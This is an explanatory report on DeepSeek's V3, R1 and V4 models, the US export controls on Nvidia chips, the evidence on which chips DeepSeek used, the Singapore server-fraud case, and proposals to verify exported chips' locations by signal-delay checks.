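# DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models and the push in Congress for tighter AI chip controls

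## DeepSeek's releases and the American chip rules they met

The hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, in 2023. On 26 December 2024 it released V3, a general-purpose language model, and on 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Both came close to the best American models of the time. DeepSeek trained V3 on American chips, although the US government had spent more than two years trying to keep the most powerful ones out of China. Members of Congress concluded that the export controls were too loose, badly enforced, or both, and by May 2025 some of them were sponsoring a bill to require a way to verify the location of exported chips. It is hard to say how much of this DeepSeek caused, because the worry about smuggled chips predates V3.

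### Why the rules aim at chips

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts repeatedly as the model works through text. V3 has 671 billion parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Each step is simple arithmetic, but the main phase of training took 2.66 million chip-hours, or about three hundred years on a single chip. DeepSeek finished it in under two months by running 2,048 chips side by side. These chips are graphics processors, or GPUs, which carry out thousands of multiplications at once. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the GPUs that AI developers want.

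Developers need chips that exchange data quickly as well as calculate quickly. No single chip can hold a model as large as V3, so the chips running it have to keep passing results to one another. V3 sends each token to nine small sub-networks, called experts, which may sit on different chips. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) calculated how this traffic limits the finished model's speed when it answers questions. They put the theoretical ceiling at about 67 tokens a second with network links of 50 gigabytes a second, and about 1,200 with links of 900 gigabytes a second.

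A government that wants to slow another country's AI work can restrict chip exports based on how fast the chips calculate or how fast they exchange data with other chips. The first American rule required a licence only for chips that were fast at both, so companies could still export chips that were fast at only one without a licence.

### The October 2022 rule and the H800

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. A company that wants to ship a controlled product to a restricted country must apply to BIS for an export licence. BIS announces in advance whether it will normally approve such applications (a "presumption of approval") or reject them (a "presumption of denial").

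It is harder to control what happens to goods after a sale. Officers from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can visit a buyer to check that the goods are where they should be, but in China they need the government's cooperation. In October 2022, the bureau's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) set a timetable for cases where a government stalls. After 60 days the company goes on a list of unverified buyers, and another 60-day process can then put it on the Entity List, a blacklist of buyers whose purchases require special licences. Three years later, *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), from Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, still described inspections in China as a problem. It also notes that exporters' liability depends on what they know about a product's end use, which limits how far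 BIS can hold them responsible.

The chip rule itself dates from 7 October 2022. BIS justified it by China's use of advanced computing for weapons design, military planning and surveillance. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for China if it met two conditions together:

1. It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting both directions.
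2. It scored 4,800 or more on a measure of processing power, which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip doing 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800.

Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both, and most applications to sell them to China faced a presumption of denial. A chip that met only the processing condition fell outside this control, so Nvidia made Chinese versions with slower links, the A800 and then the H800. Zhao and colleagues give the H800's link speed as 400 gigabytes a second, down from 900 on the H100. (The Congressional Research Service gives a cut from 600 to 400 for both Chinese chips, which matches the A100 but not the H100.)

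Slow links between chips can delay training, but engineers can work around them. DeepSeek's technical report describes scheduling V3's training so that chips calculate while data is in transit, and nearly all of the communication time overlapped with computation.

Former officials said it was clear inside the government by December 2022 that Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips would defeat the policy's purpose, according to *DeepSeek*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The government fixed the rules ten months later. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China for the year to October 2023, though that total includes other products. The H800 was on sale for nearly seven months of that year, according to *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank.

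### The October 2023 rule and the H20

On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped link speed as a test, so any data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more now needed a licence. BIS also added performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop companies from avoiding the rule by selling many small chips in place of one large one. A chip with a score as low as 1,600 needed a licence if its density reached 5.92. Sellers of chips in a middle band below these thresholds could notify BIS and wait up to 25 days to learn whether they had to apply for a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that chips under the old limits were "still useful for training advanced AI" with military applications.

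The same day, Nvidia (2023) told investors that the rule covered the A800 and H800 as well as the A100 and H100. The rule was due to take effect in mid-November, but on 23 October the government told the company that the limits on its most powerful chips applied immediately, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). After that, a Chinese company could not lawfully buy a new H800 from Nvidia without a licence, though chips already in China stayed there.

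Nvidia's next design for China was the H20, announced in November 2023. This time the company cut the processing power and kept the fast memory. The H20 performs about 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, giving it a score of 2,368, and has a density of about 2.9. The middle band began at a score of 2,400, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2, so the H20 fell outside it. The chip is weak for training, but fast memory matters more for inference, the running of a finished model. Reasoning models such as R1 require a lot of inference because they write out long chains of working. Nvidia sold the H20 to China without a licence until April 2025.

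| Chip | Difference from the standard version | Position for sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100, H100 | None | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| A800, H800 | Slower links between chips | Lawful without a licence until October 2023 |
| H20 | Much less processing power, fast memory | Lawful without a licence until April 2025 |
| Blackwell | The generation after the H100 | Full version never approved as of early 2026 |

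The limits have loosened as well as tightened. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in return for payments to the government. *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, examines the deal's legal basis.

In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also extended the licence requirement to many countries besides China, among them Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. BIS would normally approve sales to most of these countries, but it wanted to see the shipments. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (BIS, 2023) attributes this to reports that countries of concern were using third countries to "divert or access restricted items". Diversion means moving a lawfully exported chip to a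 country or user that is not allowed to have it, and smuggling is the deliberate form. BIS was writing rules against diversion fourteen months before V3 came out, which matters for judging DeepSeek's influence.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's last large step was the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued on 15 January 2025, five days before DeepSeek released R1. It sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners could receive advanced chips without a licence. Most other countries were in a middle tier, with a cap on the total computing power each could receive and an easier route for data centres that BIS had approved in advance. China, Russia and North Korea were in the bottom tier, where licence applications faced a presumption of denial. The rule also covered the parameters of the most advanced American AI models, and it was meant to stop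 Chinese companies from getting American computing power through third countries, including by renting it over the internet. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

### What DeepSeek released, and the market's delayed reaction

V3 was comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard models. It answered 88.5 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad exam in academic and professional subjects, and led on competitive programming problems. It did worse than both American models on factual questions in English. DeepSeek published the parameters for anyone to download and put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

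R1 started from the same base model. DeepSeek first tried to train it to reason almost entirely through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training strengthens whatever led to good ones. The resulting model, R1-Zero, reasoned well but mixed languages and was hard to read. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company then trained R1, starting with thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning. The company next trained the model on both reasoning and ordinary writing, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, in mathematics and programming.

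Investors hardly reacted to either release at first. They sold on Monday 27 January, a month after V3's release and a week after R1's. By then DeepSeek's free app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's store. Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17 per cent. Its market value fell by $593 billion according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* and by $589 billion according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia's $589 Billion DeepSeek Rout Is Largest in Market History*. Either figure was more than any company had ever lost in a day.

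The sellers feared that if good models could be this cheap, the American leaders in AI and Nvidia, which supplied their chips, were worth less than previously thought. Those who sold Nvidia were betting that advanced chips would matter less. Many in Congress drew nearly the opposite lesson and wanted tighter controls because they thought the chips mattered too much to let China have them.

### How a bill moves, and what a cosponsor's name is worth

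Any member of the House or Senate can sponsor a bill by introducing it. The bill then goes to a committee, which for export controls is usually Foreign Affairs in the House and Banking in the Senate. Most bills go no further. If the committee's chair takes one up, the members can amend it and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Both chambers must then pass the same text before it goes to the president. A bill that hasn't reached the president when the two-year Congress ends lapses, and its supporters have to start again.

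Members of Congress often try to attach unrelated measures to the defence authorisation bill, which sets military policy each year, because it nearly always passes. A proposal can become law this way without a floor vote of its own, but it can also be dropped in the final negotiations between the House and Senate.

Cosponsors are members who formally sign on to someone else's bill, and Congress records the date each one does so. Researchers studying influence can count the names before and after an event, but a signature shows that a member was willing to back the bill in public on that day, not why. The member may have read about DeepSeek or may owe the sponsor a favour. Some sponsors add names only in pairs, one from each party, in which case the date reflects when a partner was found. Cosponsors also don't have to vote for the bill or work for it.

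### Focusing events and four tests

DeepSeek's releases may have been what political scientists call a focusing event. John Kingdon used the term in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) for a crisis or disaster that can push a problem up the government's agenda. He doubted that such events do much alone. They tend to work by confirming a worry that people already had, and they help advocates who have a proposal ready and need a problem to attach it to. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines a focusing event more narrowly, as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, concentrates that harm on a particular place or group, and reaches the public and policymakers at about the same time.

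Birkland had in mind events like earthquakes and oil spills, which DeepSeek only partly resembles. The crash of 27 January was sudden, and everyone heard of it at the same time; some American policymakers spoke of a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. The harm is less clear, because a good Chinese language model hurts the United States only on a certain view of the competition between the two countries, while an oil spill plainly damages the coast it reaches. People could also draw opposite conclusions from the event. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* argued that controls could still slow China if the United States prevented large-scale smuggling. Others thought that controls spur China to build its own technology. So even if DeepSeek created an opportunity for new policy, someone still had to argue for tighter controls.

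Four questions help to separate DeepSeek's effect on a letter, bill or rule from everything else that was going on.

1. Did the action follow the event closely? For most of Congress the clock starts on 27 January and not with V3. The calendar can mislead here, since a new Congress had opened on 3 January 2025 and members who wanted to revive old bills had to reintroduce them anyway.
2. Does the text name DeepSeek? If it does, the author found the event useful. That is weaker than showing that the event moved the author to act, because mentioning a headline costs nothing.
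3. Did the proposal exist before? If so, DeepSeek did not produce the idea, though it may have found it sponsors.
4. Do other events explain the timing better? Candidates include smuggling cases, trade talks with China and decisions to allow or stop particular chip sales.

Timing alone does not show that a rule was a response to DeepSeek. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule twenty days after V3, but it would almost certainly have done so that month even if DeepSeek had released nothing. It had been acting on diversion through third countries since October 2023, and in October 2024 it had opened its programme of pre-approved buyers to data centres around the world.

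## Which chips DeepSeek used and how it got them

Some members of Congress blamed the export controls for DeepSeek's success. Whether the rule or its enforcement was at fault depends on which chips DeepSeek used. If it trained V3 and R1 on H800s that Nvidia had sold lawfully, the October 2022 rule was too loose, and BIS had already tightened it more than a year before Congress took notice. If it used smuggled H100s, the rule was tight enough but enforcement had failed.

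DeepSeek has published detailed figures for its training runs, but information about its other chips comes only from outside estimates and the claims of officials, most of whom are anonymous.

### The published figures

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that V3's full training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, or about 57 days with 2,048 chips running together. DeepSeek assumed that renting an H800 costs $2 an hour, which gives the well-known total of $5.6 million.

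The R1 paper that DeepSeek posted in January 2025 did not give a training cost, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. DeepSeek supplied one that September, when the journal *Nature* published a revised version. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company trained R1-Zero for about 198 hours and R1 for about 80, both on 512 H800s. It used another 5,000 chip-hours to produce training examples for R1.

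| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3, final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Examples for training R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Both models | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The last three stages before the total add up to $294,000, the figure headlines gave as the cost of R1. It covers only the step from V3's base model to R1. The base model had already cost about $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

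The $5.9 million is a notional rent for what DeepSeek calls "our cluster", so it doesn't include what a company with its own cluster must spend up front to buy, house and connect the chips. It also excludes salaries, earlier research and experiments, the training of an early R1-type model whose reasoning DeepSeek used in V3's final tuning, and the cost of running the finished models for millions of users. Estimates for the whole V3 project range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

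All of this is consistent with the published figure, which measures the chip time in the final run. Outsiders can roughly check that figure. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each active parameter and each token. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on any one token, so its training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reached a similar total, 2.9 × 10²⁴, from its own formulas and converted it to about 2.5 million chip-hours, some 10 per cent below DeepSeek's number. In November 2026, Will DePue calculated in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* that the run used 2,000 to 2,500 chips, compared with the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed.

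Meta used 30.84 million H100 hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). That is eleven times V3's total, and on better chips. Most of the gap comes from V3's design, because Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token, eleven times the 37 billion that V3 uses. A hidden stock of chips isn't needed to explain the difference.

These sums show that about 2,000 chips of this class could have trained V3, but not that the chips were H800s, because the H100 differs mainly in having faster links between chips. DePue also examined V3's published parameters for traces of the hardware and found that they matched Hopper, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, H800 and H200. The method can't distinguish between those three.

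DeepSeek's work to schedule V3's training around slow links between chips is better evidence that it used H800s. A company with thousands of H100s to spare for the run would have had much less reason to do that work. This evidence is circumstantial, but it would take a lot of work to fake, and DeepSeek published the methods for other engineers to try.

### The A100s and the hedge fund

In the *Nature* supplement, DeepSeek acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s, CTV News reported. The company said it had used them to prepare experiments on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters. Because the A100 is a restricted chip, the acknowledgment can sound like an admission of wrongdoing.

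High-Flyer, the hedge fund of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng, had collected 10,000 Nvidia GPUs in 2021, before the bans, according to The Edge Singapore. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, an April 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, describes the same stock as 10,000 A100s in a High-Flyer computing system called Firefly, to which DeepSeek had shared access. A Chinese company that bought A100s in 2021 broke no American rule by keeping them. The committee, which investigates China and recommends policy but cannot send bills to the floor, also put High-Flyer's initial funding of DeepSeek at $420 million, about 75 times the cost of V3's final training run.

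### The estimate of DeepSeek's whole stock

DeepSeek also needed chips for research and for answering users' questions. The estimate that Washington relied on most came from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry. The committee quoted the firm's January 2025 estimate that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips and had ordered thousands more H20s.

| Chip | SemiAnalysis's estimate | When Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence |
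|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Until October 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | From its launch until October 2023 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Until October 2022, when the chip was new |
| H20 | 30,000 | From its launch until April 2025 |

All four figures are suspiciously round, and the committee repeated them without explaining how SemiAnalysis reached them. The A100 figure at least matches what others reported about High-Flyer. The H800 figure is about five times the number of chips used in V3's training run, which would leave plenty for R1 and experiments.

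From this estimate the committee concluded that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips "currently restricted from export to the PRC". It presumably meant the 30,000 chips other than H20s, since it was still urging the government to restrict the H20. The phrase is accurate but misleading, because a licence requirement applies at the time of export, and DeepSeek could have bought all of its A100s and H800s lawfully before they were restricted. On SemiAnalysis's numbers, DeepSeek could have bought 50,000 of the 60,000 chips lawfully.

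The 10,000 H100s are harder to explain. Nvidia had barely begun to sell the H100 when BIS restricted it, so it is unlikely that so many entered China legally. But the committee said that DeepSeek probably had "access" to these chips, and it could have had that without smuggling by renting time on them in data centres outside China. The AI Diffusion Rule was meant to close this loophole, and the committee was still asking for limits on remote access in April 2025.

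In June 2025, American officials made a stronger claim, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained "large volumes" of H100s after the controls took effect, according to a later Reuters story carried by CTV News. The officials gave no number in that account. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. DeepSeek's papers list H800s for the training runs and A100s for the early experiments.

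Neither the officials' claim nor Nvidia's denial is easy to rely on. Officials may have intelligence that they can't publish, but outsiders can't check an anonymous claim that gives no number or supplier. Nvidia had billions of dollars in Chinese sales to protect. It also knows what it sold to DeepSeek but can't know everything that resellers delivered, so its denial is stronger evidence about the H800s than about the H100s.

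*Rethinking LLM Advancement* records Liang's statement that DeepSeek's problem was the bans on shipping advanced chips, never money. People on both sides of the debate quote remarks like this. It suggests that DeepSeek was short of good chips in 2024, which would be hard to reconcile with a large secret stock. A shortage would also give the company a motive to look for more.

### The Singapore inquiry

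Within days of the crash in Nvidia's shares, news organisations reported that the US government was investigating whether DeepSeek had bought restricted chips through other countries. Bloomberg reported that the inquiry covered middlemen in Singapore, according to The Star's *Singapore arrests three in case linked to Nvidia server fraud* (2025).

Customers in Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's billings in one quarter, more than those in any other country except the United States (Tan, 2026, *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*). A Singaporean trade minister told parliament on 18 February 2025 that products physically delivered to Singapore brought in less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. The rest was billed to businesses in Singapore for goods that went elsewhere. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which put the delivered share at under 2 per cent,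 saw this gap as a reason to ask whether Chinese customers were diverting chips. That is a fair question, but the billings don't establish where the chips went, because a multinational company can pay from a Singapore office for servers it installs in Ohio.

On 27 February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud: Aaron Woon Guo Jie and Alan Wei Zhaolun, both Singaporean, and Li Ming, a Chinese national. Two months later the committee wrote that the charges concerned the illegal export of advanced Nvidia chips "to DeepSeek in China". It cited a Reuters story whose headline attributed even the link between the case and Nvidia to the media.

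The charges, as reporters described them, don't mention DeepSeek. Prosecutors accused Woon and Wei of falsely promising a server supplier that they wouldn't pass the goods to anyone but the authorised end user, according to The Star's *Three charged with fraud that media linked to Nvidia chips* (2025). The link to DeepSeek came from the broadcaster Channel News Asia, which "understood" that the case involved chips for the company and gave no source. Singapore's government didn't immediately respond to reporters' questions about the link. The committee presented the broadcaster's unsourced claim as the substance of a criminal charge.

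The committee also pointed out that the arrests came right after its leaders had written a letter about smuggling through Singapore. But Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said on 3 March 2025 that the investigation began with an anonymous tip that hadn't come from any country, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). The tip concerned servers that had gone on to Malaysia and possibly from there to an unknown destination.

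The case has since grown considerably. In March 2025 prosecutors told the court it involved $390 million of transactions, according to Reuters' *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions* (2025). Singapore Law Watch's *Up to $1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud* reports that about $250 million related to Wei and Woon and $140 million to Li.

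In July 2026 prosecutors also charged four companies. Three of them belong to the Aperia Group, where Wei was chief executive and Woon head of sales. The July charges allege that between November 2023 and February 2025, Wei, Woon and the group's finance chief, Jenny Lim, told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it was buying. Li allegedly told Super Micro that the fourth company, Luxuriate Your Life, would keep its servers and lease them out. In *Nvidia chips case*, Chua (2026) mentioned DeepSeek only as background to American concern about the controls. Alkhatib (2026) reported in *Nvidia chips case* that Wei and the Aperia companies were contesting all the charges. The cases were still pending in July 2026.

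Shi Bingzhe, the latest defendant, appeared in court in November 2026. Two companies linked to Shi allegedly bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 deals, and Shi faces one charge for each deal. Singapore has now charged five people and six companies, according to AsiaOne.

If each of the 917 servers in the alleged trade held eight AI chips, as the servers in DeepSeek's clusters do, together they held about 7,300 chips, more than three times the number used to train V3. The published accounts of the charges don't identify the chips or the final user. Convictions would show that the defendants deceived the American and Taiwanese companies that supplied the servers, but not that DeepSeek received any of them.

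### Nvidia's help with V3

On 28 January 2026, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the contents of documents he had requested from Nvidia. In the letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), he wrote that Nvidia staff had helped DeepSeek train its models far more efficiently. In his view, this help let DeepSeek get nearly the best available performance out of H800s and so weakened the export controls.

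Moolenaar quoted two phrases from Nvidia's records to support this. One credited the gains to an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". The other gave V3's training time as only 2.788 million H800 hours. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) attributed the co-design phrase to Nvidia and used it in the headline. But both phrases appear word for word in the technical report DeepSeek published in December 2024, where the company was describing its own work. Someone at Nvidia may have been summarising that report. The quotations don't show what Nvidia's engineers contributed or independently confirm the 2.788 million hours.

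Nvidia probably did help DeepSeek. Chipmakers usually examine an important new model before its release so that it will run well on their products, and DeepSeek had worked closely with Nvidia in the past, according to DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*. Moolenaar also conceded that DeepSeek was on no American blacklist at the time and that Nvidia gave it the standard support for a commercial partner. The documents cover 2024, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia says Chinese military dependence on American tech would be nonsensical*, which relayed a Reuters report. Moolenaar objected to what happened later, when Chinese military bodies reportedly began using DeepSeek's models. Nvidia replied that it made no sense for China's military to depend on American technology.

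In 2025, the committee suggested that DeepSeek owed its success to illegal imports. Nine months after the committee's report, Moolenaar, its chair, argued in his letter that DeepSeek had succeeded on H800s with help from Nvidia. This argument faults a weak export rule and a cooperative supplier, and it does not depend on smuggling.

### Blackwell chips and DeepSeek-V4

The case that DeepSeek used banned chips is much stronger for its later models. In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the company was training its next model on chips smuggled into China. On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its newest model on Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips, which BIS didn't allow Nvidia to ship to China. The official thought the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia (Reuters,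 *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026).

That account came from a single unnamed person, who declined to say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek and the Commerce Department didn't respond. Former Biden officials still treated the smuggling as fact, and the allegation soon became part of the fight in Congress over chip sales to China.

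The official also expected DeepSeek to remove the technical signs that it had used American chips. The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia, sources say* reported that the company kept the new model, V4, from Nvidia and AMD before its release but gave it to Huawei several weeks early to tune its own chips. Reuters couldn't determine why. Such tuning helps a finished model run well, so Huawei's early access reveals little about the chips that trained it.

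DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 in two versions, Flash and Pro. Anyone could download the parameters, so DePue was able to search them for evidence of which chips DeepSeek had used. Before training begins, a program fills a model with random starting values, in a pattern that depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Training changes the values but leaves faint traces of them. DePue recovered these traces and searched about 6 trillion combinations of random seeds and chip layouts for one that would reproduce them. V4-Flash matched a layout with 148 cores, which fits Nvidia's B200 and B300 Blackwell chips. V4-Pro matched one with 152, which fits the GB200 and GB300, also Blackwell chips.

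With so many combinations, some will match by luck. DePue expected the best chance match to be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. Unemployment Labs identified six Chinese models as Blackwell models, including both versions of V4, and their best matches were all at least 49 standard deviations above it. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had publicly disclosed their hardware. For V4-Flash, DePue reproduced the match on real Blackwell chips and ruled out the one known alternative, specially configured AMD hardware. That alternative is very unlikely for V4-Pro.

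This is far better evidence of the type of chip than the word of one anonymous official. It identifies only the hardware on which DeepSeek created V4's starting values, and a developer could start a model on one chip and train it on another, though that would be odd for a run that DePue estimates at 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for the Pro version. But the parameters don't show where the chips were or who bought them. DeepSeek could have used a data centre abroad. DePue cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwells were being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The claim about Inner Mongolia and most of the case that DeepSeek broke American law still depend on the official.

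### Smuggling and the two models that alarmed Congress

V4 came out more than a year after the events that moved Congress, and DeepSeek's conduct in 2026 is poor evidence about how it trained V3 in 2024. When DeepSeek was building V3, the H800s it needed had recently been legal to buy, but Nvidia had never been legally allowed to send China the chips DeepSeek wanted for V4.

Nobody has published evidence that DeepSeek trained V3 or R1 on smuggled chips. According to The Decoder, Nvidia confirmed that the H800s used to train R1 had reached DeepSeek before the restrictions on them took effect. No public invoices back this up, and Nvidia is an interested party. But the claim is easy to believe, since V3 needed only 2,048 H800s and Nvidia was free to sell them in China for much of 2023. The officials who spoke of H100s in June 2025 said that DeepSeek had them, but in the published account they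 didn't say that it had trained V3 or R1 on them.

Smuggled chips could still have helped in ways that the published figures wouldn't show. DeepSeek could have run its early experiments on H100s, or used them to answer users' questions while the H800s were busy with training. The SemiAnalysis estimate and the officials' claims are both consistent with this, but neither gives details that would confirm it.

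The best-supported account is that DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s, which the United States had allowed Nvidia to sell to China. A system for checking the location of exported chips would have found them in China, as permitted.

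## Proposals to verify chip locations before DeepSeek

In May 2024, before DeepSeek released V3, Asher Brass and Onni Aarne described a design for a system to verify chip locations in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They wanted to catch diverted chips, a different problem from DeepSeek's use of H800s.

### How a delay check works

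Signals in a fibre-optic cable cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in empty space. A chip that answers a message very quickly therefore can't be far away. To use this, the verifier, which could be BIS or the chip's manufacturer, sets up servers in known and secure places. Brass and Aarne call these servers landmarks. A check has four steps:

1. A landmark sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number that nobody could have predicted, and starts a timer.
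2. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends the result back.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature. Only the holder of that key could have produced it, so the landmark knows which chip replied. Because the number is new each time, nobody can record an old reply and play it back.
4. The landmark halves the time that the exchange took and multiplies it by 200 kilometres per millisecond.

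If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most (*t* / 2) × 200 kilometres away. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. It may be much closer, since routers, congestion and the chip's processing take up some of that time.

Brass and Aarne gave the example of a landmark in Osaka and a chip bought by a Japanese company. If the company installs the chip in Tokyo, a signal takes about 4.7 milliseconds to reach Osaka. That puts the chip within 933 kilometres of the landmark and makes it implausible that the chip is in China. If the company secretly resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the signal takes about 24 milliseconds. The chip could then be anywhere within 4,848 kilometres, an area that includes Japan and nearly all of China, so an investigator has a reason to ask questions.

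A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is not in China, but a slow one does very little to prove that it is. Internet traffic takes detours, and some routes are far slower than the distance would suggest. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away.

This asymmetry makes the check harder to cheat. A smuggler can easily delay a chip's replies, but that only makes the chip look farther from the landmark, when the smuggler needs it to look near. Making it look nearer takes a faster connection, so Brass and Aarne worried about dark fibre, spare cable that a company can lease for its own traffic to avoid congestion and detours. Dark fibre could fool a system that estimates a chip's position from ordinary internet delays, but it can't break the 200-kilometre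 limit, because light travels no faster in a leased cable than in any other.

A radio or laser link might defeat the test, since those signals travel at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond. The verifier can guard against this by using 300 in the formula, but then more chips that are where their owners say they are will fail. The limit for the Tokyo chip would grow from 933 to about 1,400 kilometres, far enough to reach the Chinese coast. Brass and Aarne tried the stricter test on real network delays and thought it might fail to clear chips in their declared locations more than half the time. More landmarks close to the chips would help.

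Brass and Aarne still expected the system to be cheap, with a rough estimate of under $1 million to set it up and run it for several years. It would probably need only a few dozen landmarks, mostly in East Asia, parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe, where permitted and forbidden countries lie close together. Nvidia's existing chips had security hardware that could probably hold the key and sign the replies, so Nvidia might be able to add the feature through a software update. Nobody had built the system at that point. Doubts about feasibility later became one of the industry's main objections to the Chip Security Act.

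### Why not GPS, and what a delay check misses

GPS is far more precise and can place a device within a few metres, but the receiver works out its own position and then reports it, so the verifier has to trust the report. Civilian GPS signals are also unencrypted and easy to imitate. IAPS cites researchers who built a working attack for about $200, and a University of Texas team that steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments registering anything wrong. Satellite signals often can't get through the walls of data centres either, according to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). Internet addresses are no better as evidence, since anyone can make traffic appear to come from another country.

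A delay check avoids these weaknesses but depends entirely on the secret key. Someone who copied the key out of a chip in China could load it into a small device in Malaysia, which would pass every test in the chip's place. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that Nvidia puts the key on the chip itself, where it is very small and hard to remove. That would stop most smugglers but might not stop a government laboratory. Nvidia has said it did not design the security of its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

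Short distances are another difficulty. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 kilometres from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, so a landmark in Gdansk would need a reply within one millisecond to show that a chip wasn't in Kaliningrad. A chip that doesn't reply at all may be being smuggled, or it may be broken, switched off or on a network with no outside connection. To follow up, an investigator needs a record of who bought the chip and where it was supposed to go, so Brass and Aarne wanted to combine the checks with a central chip registry.

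Even a perfect location check wouldn't show who is using a chip or for what. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which could be running cloud services for an American company or be part of a training cluster controlled by a middleman with ties to China. A Chinese developer who rents chips in Singapore over the internet doesn't have to move them, so the check would report their location correctly without detecting the developer's access.

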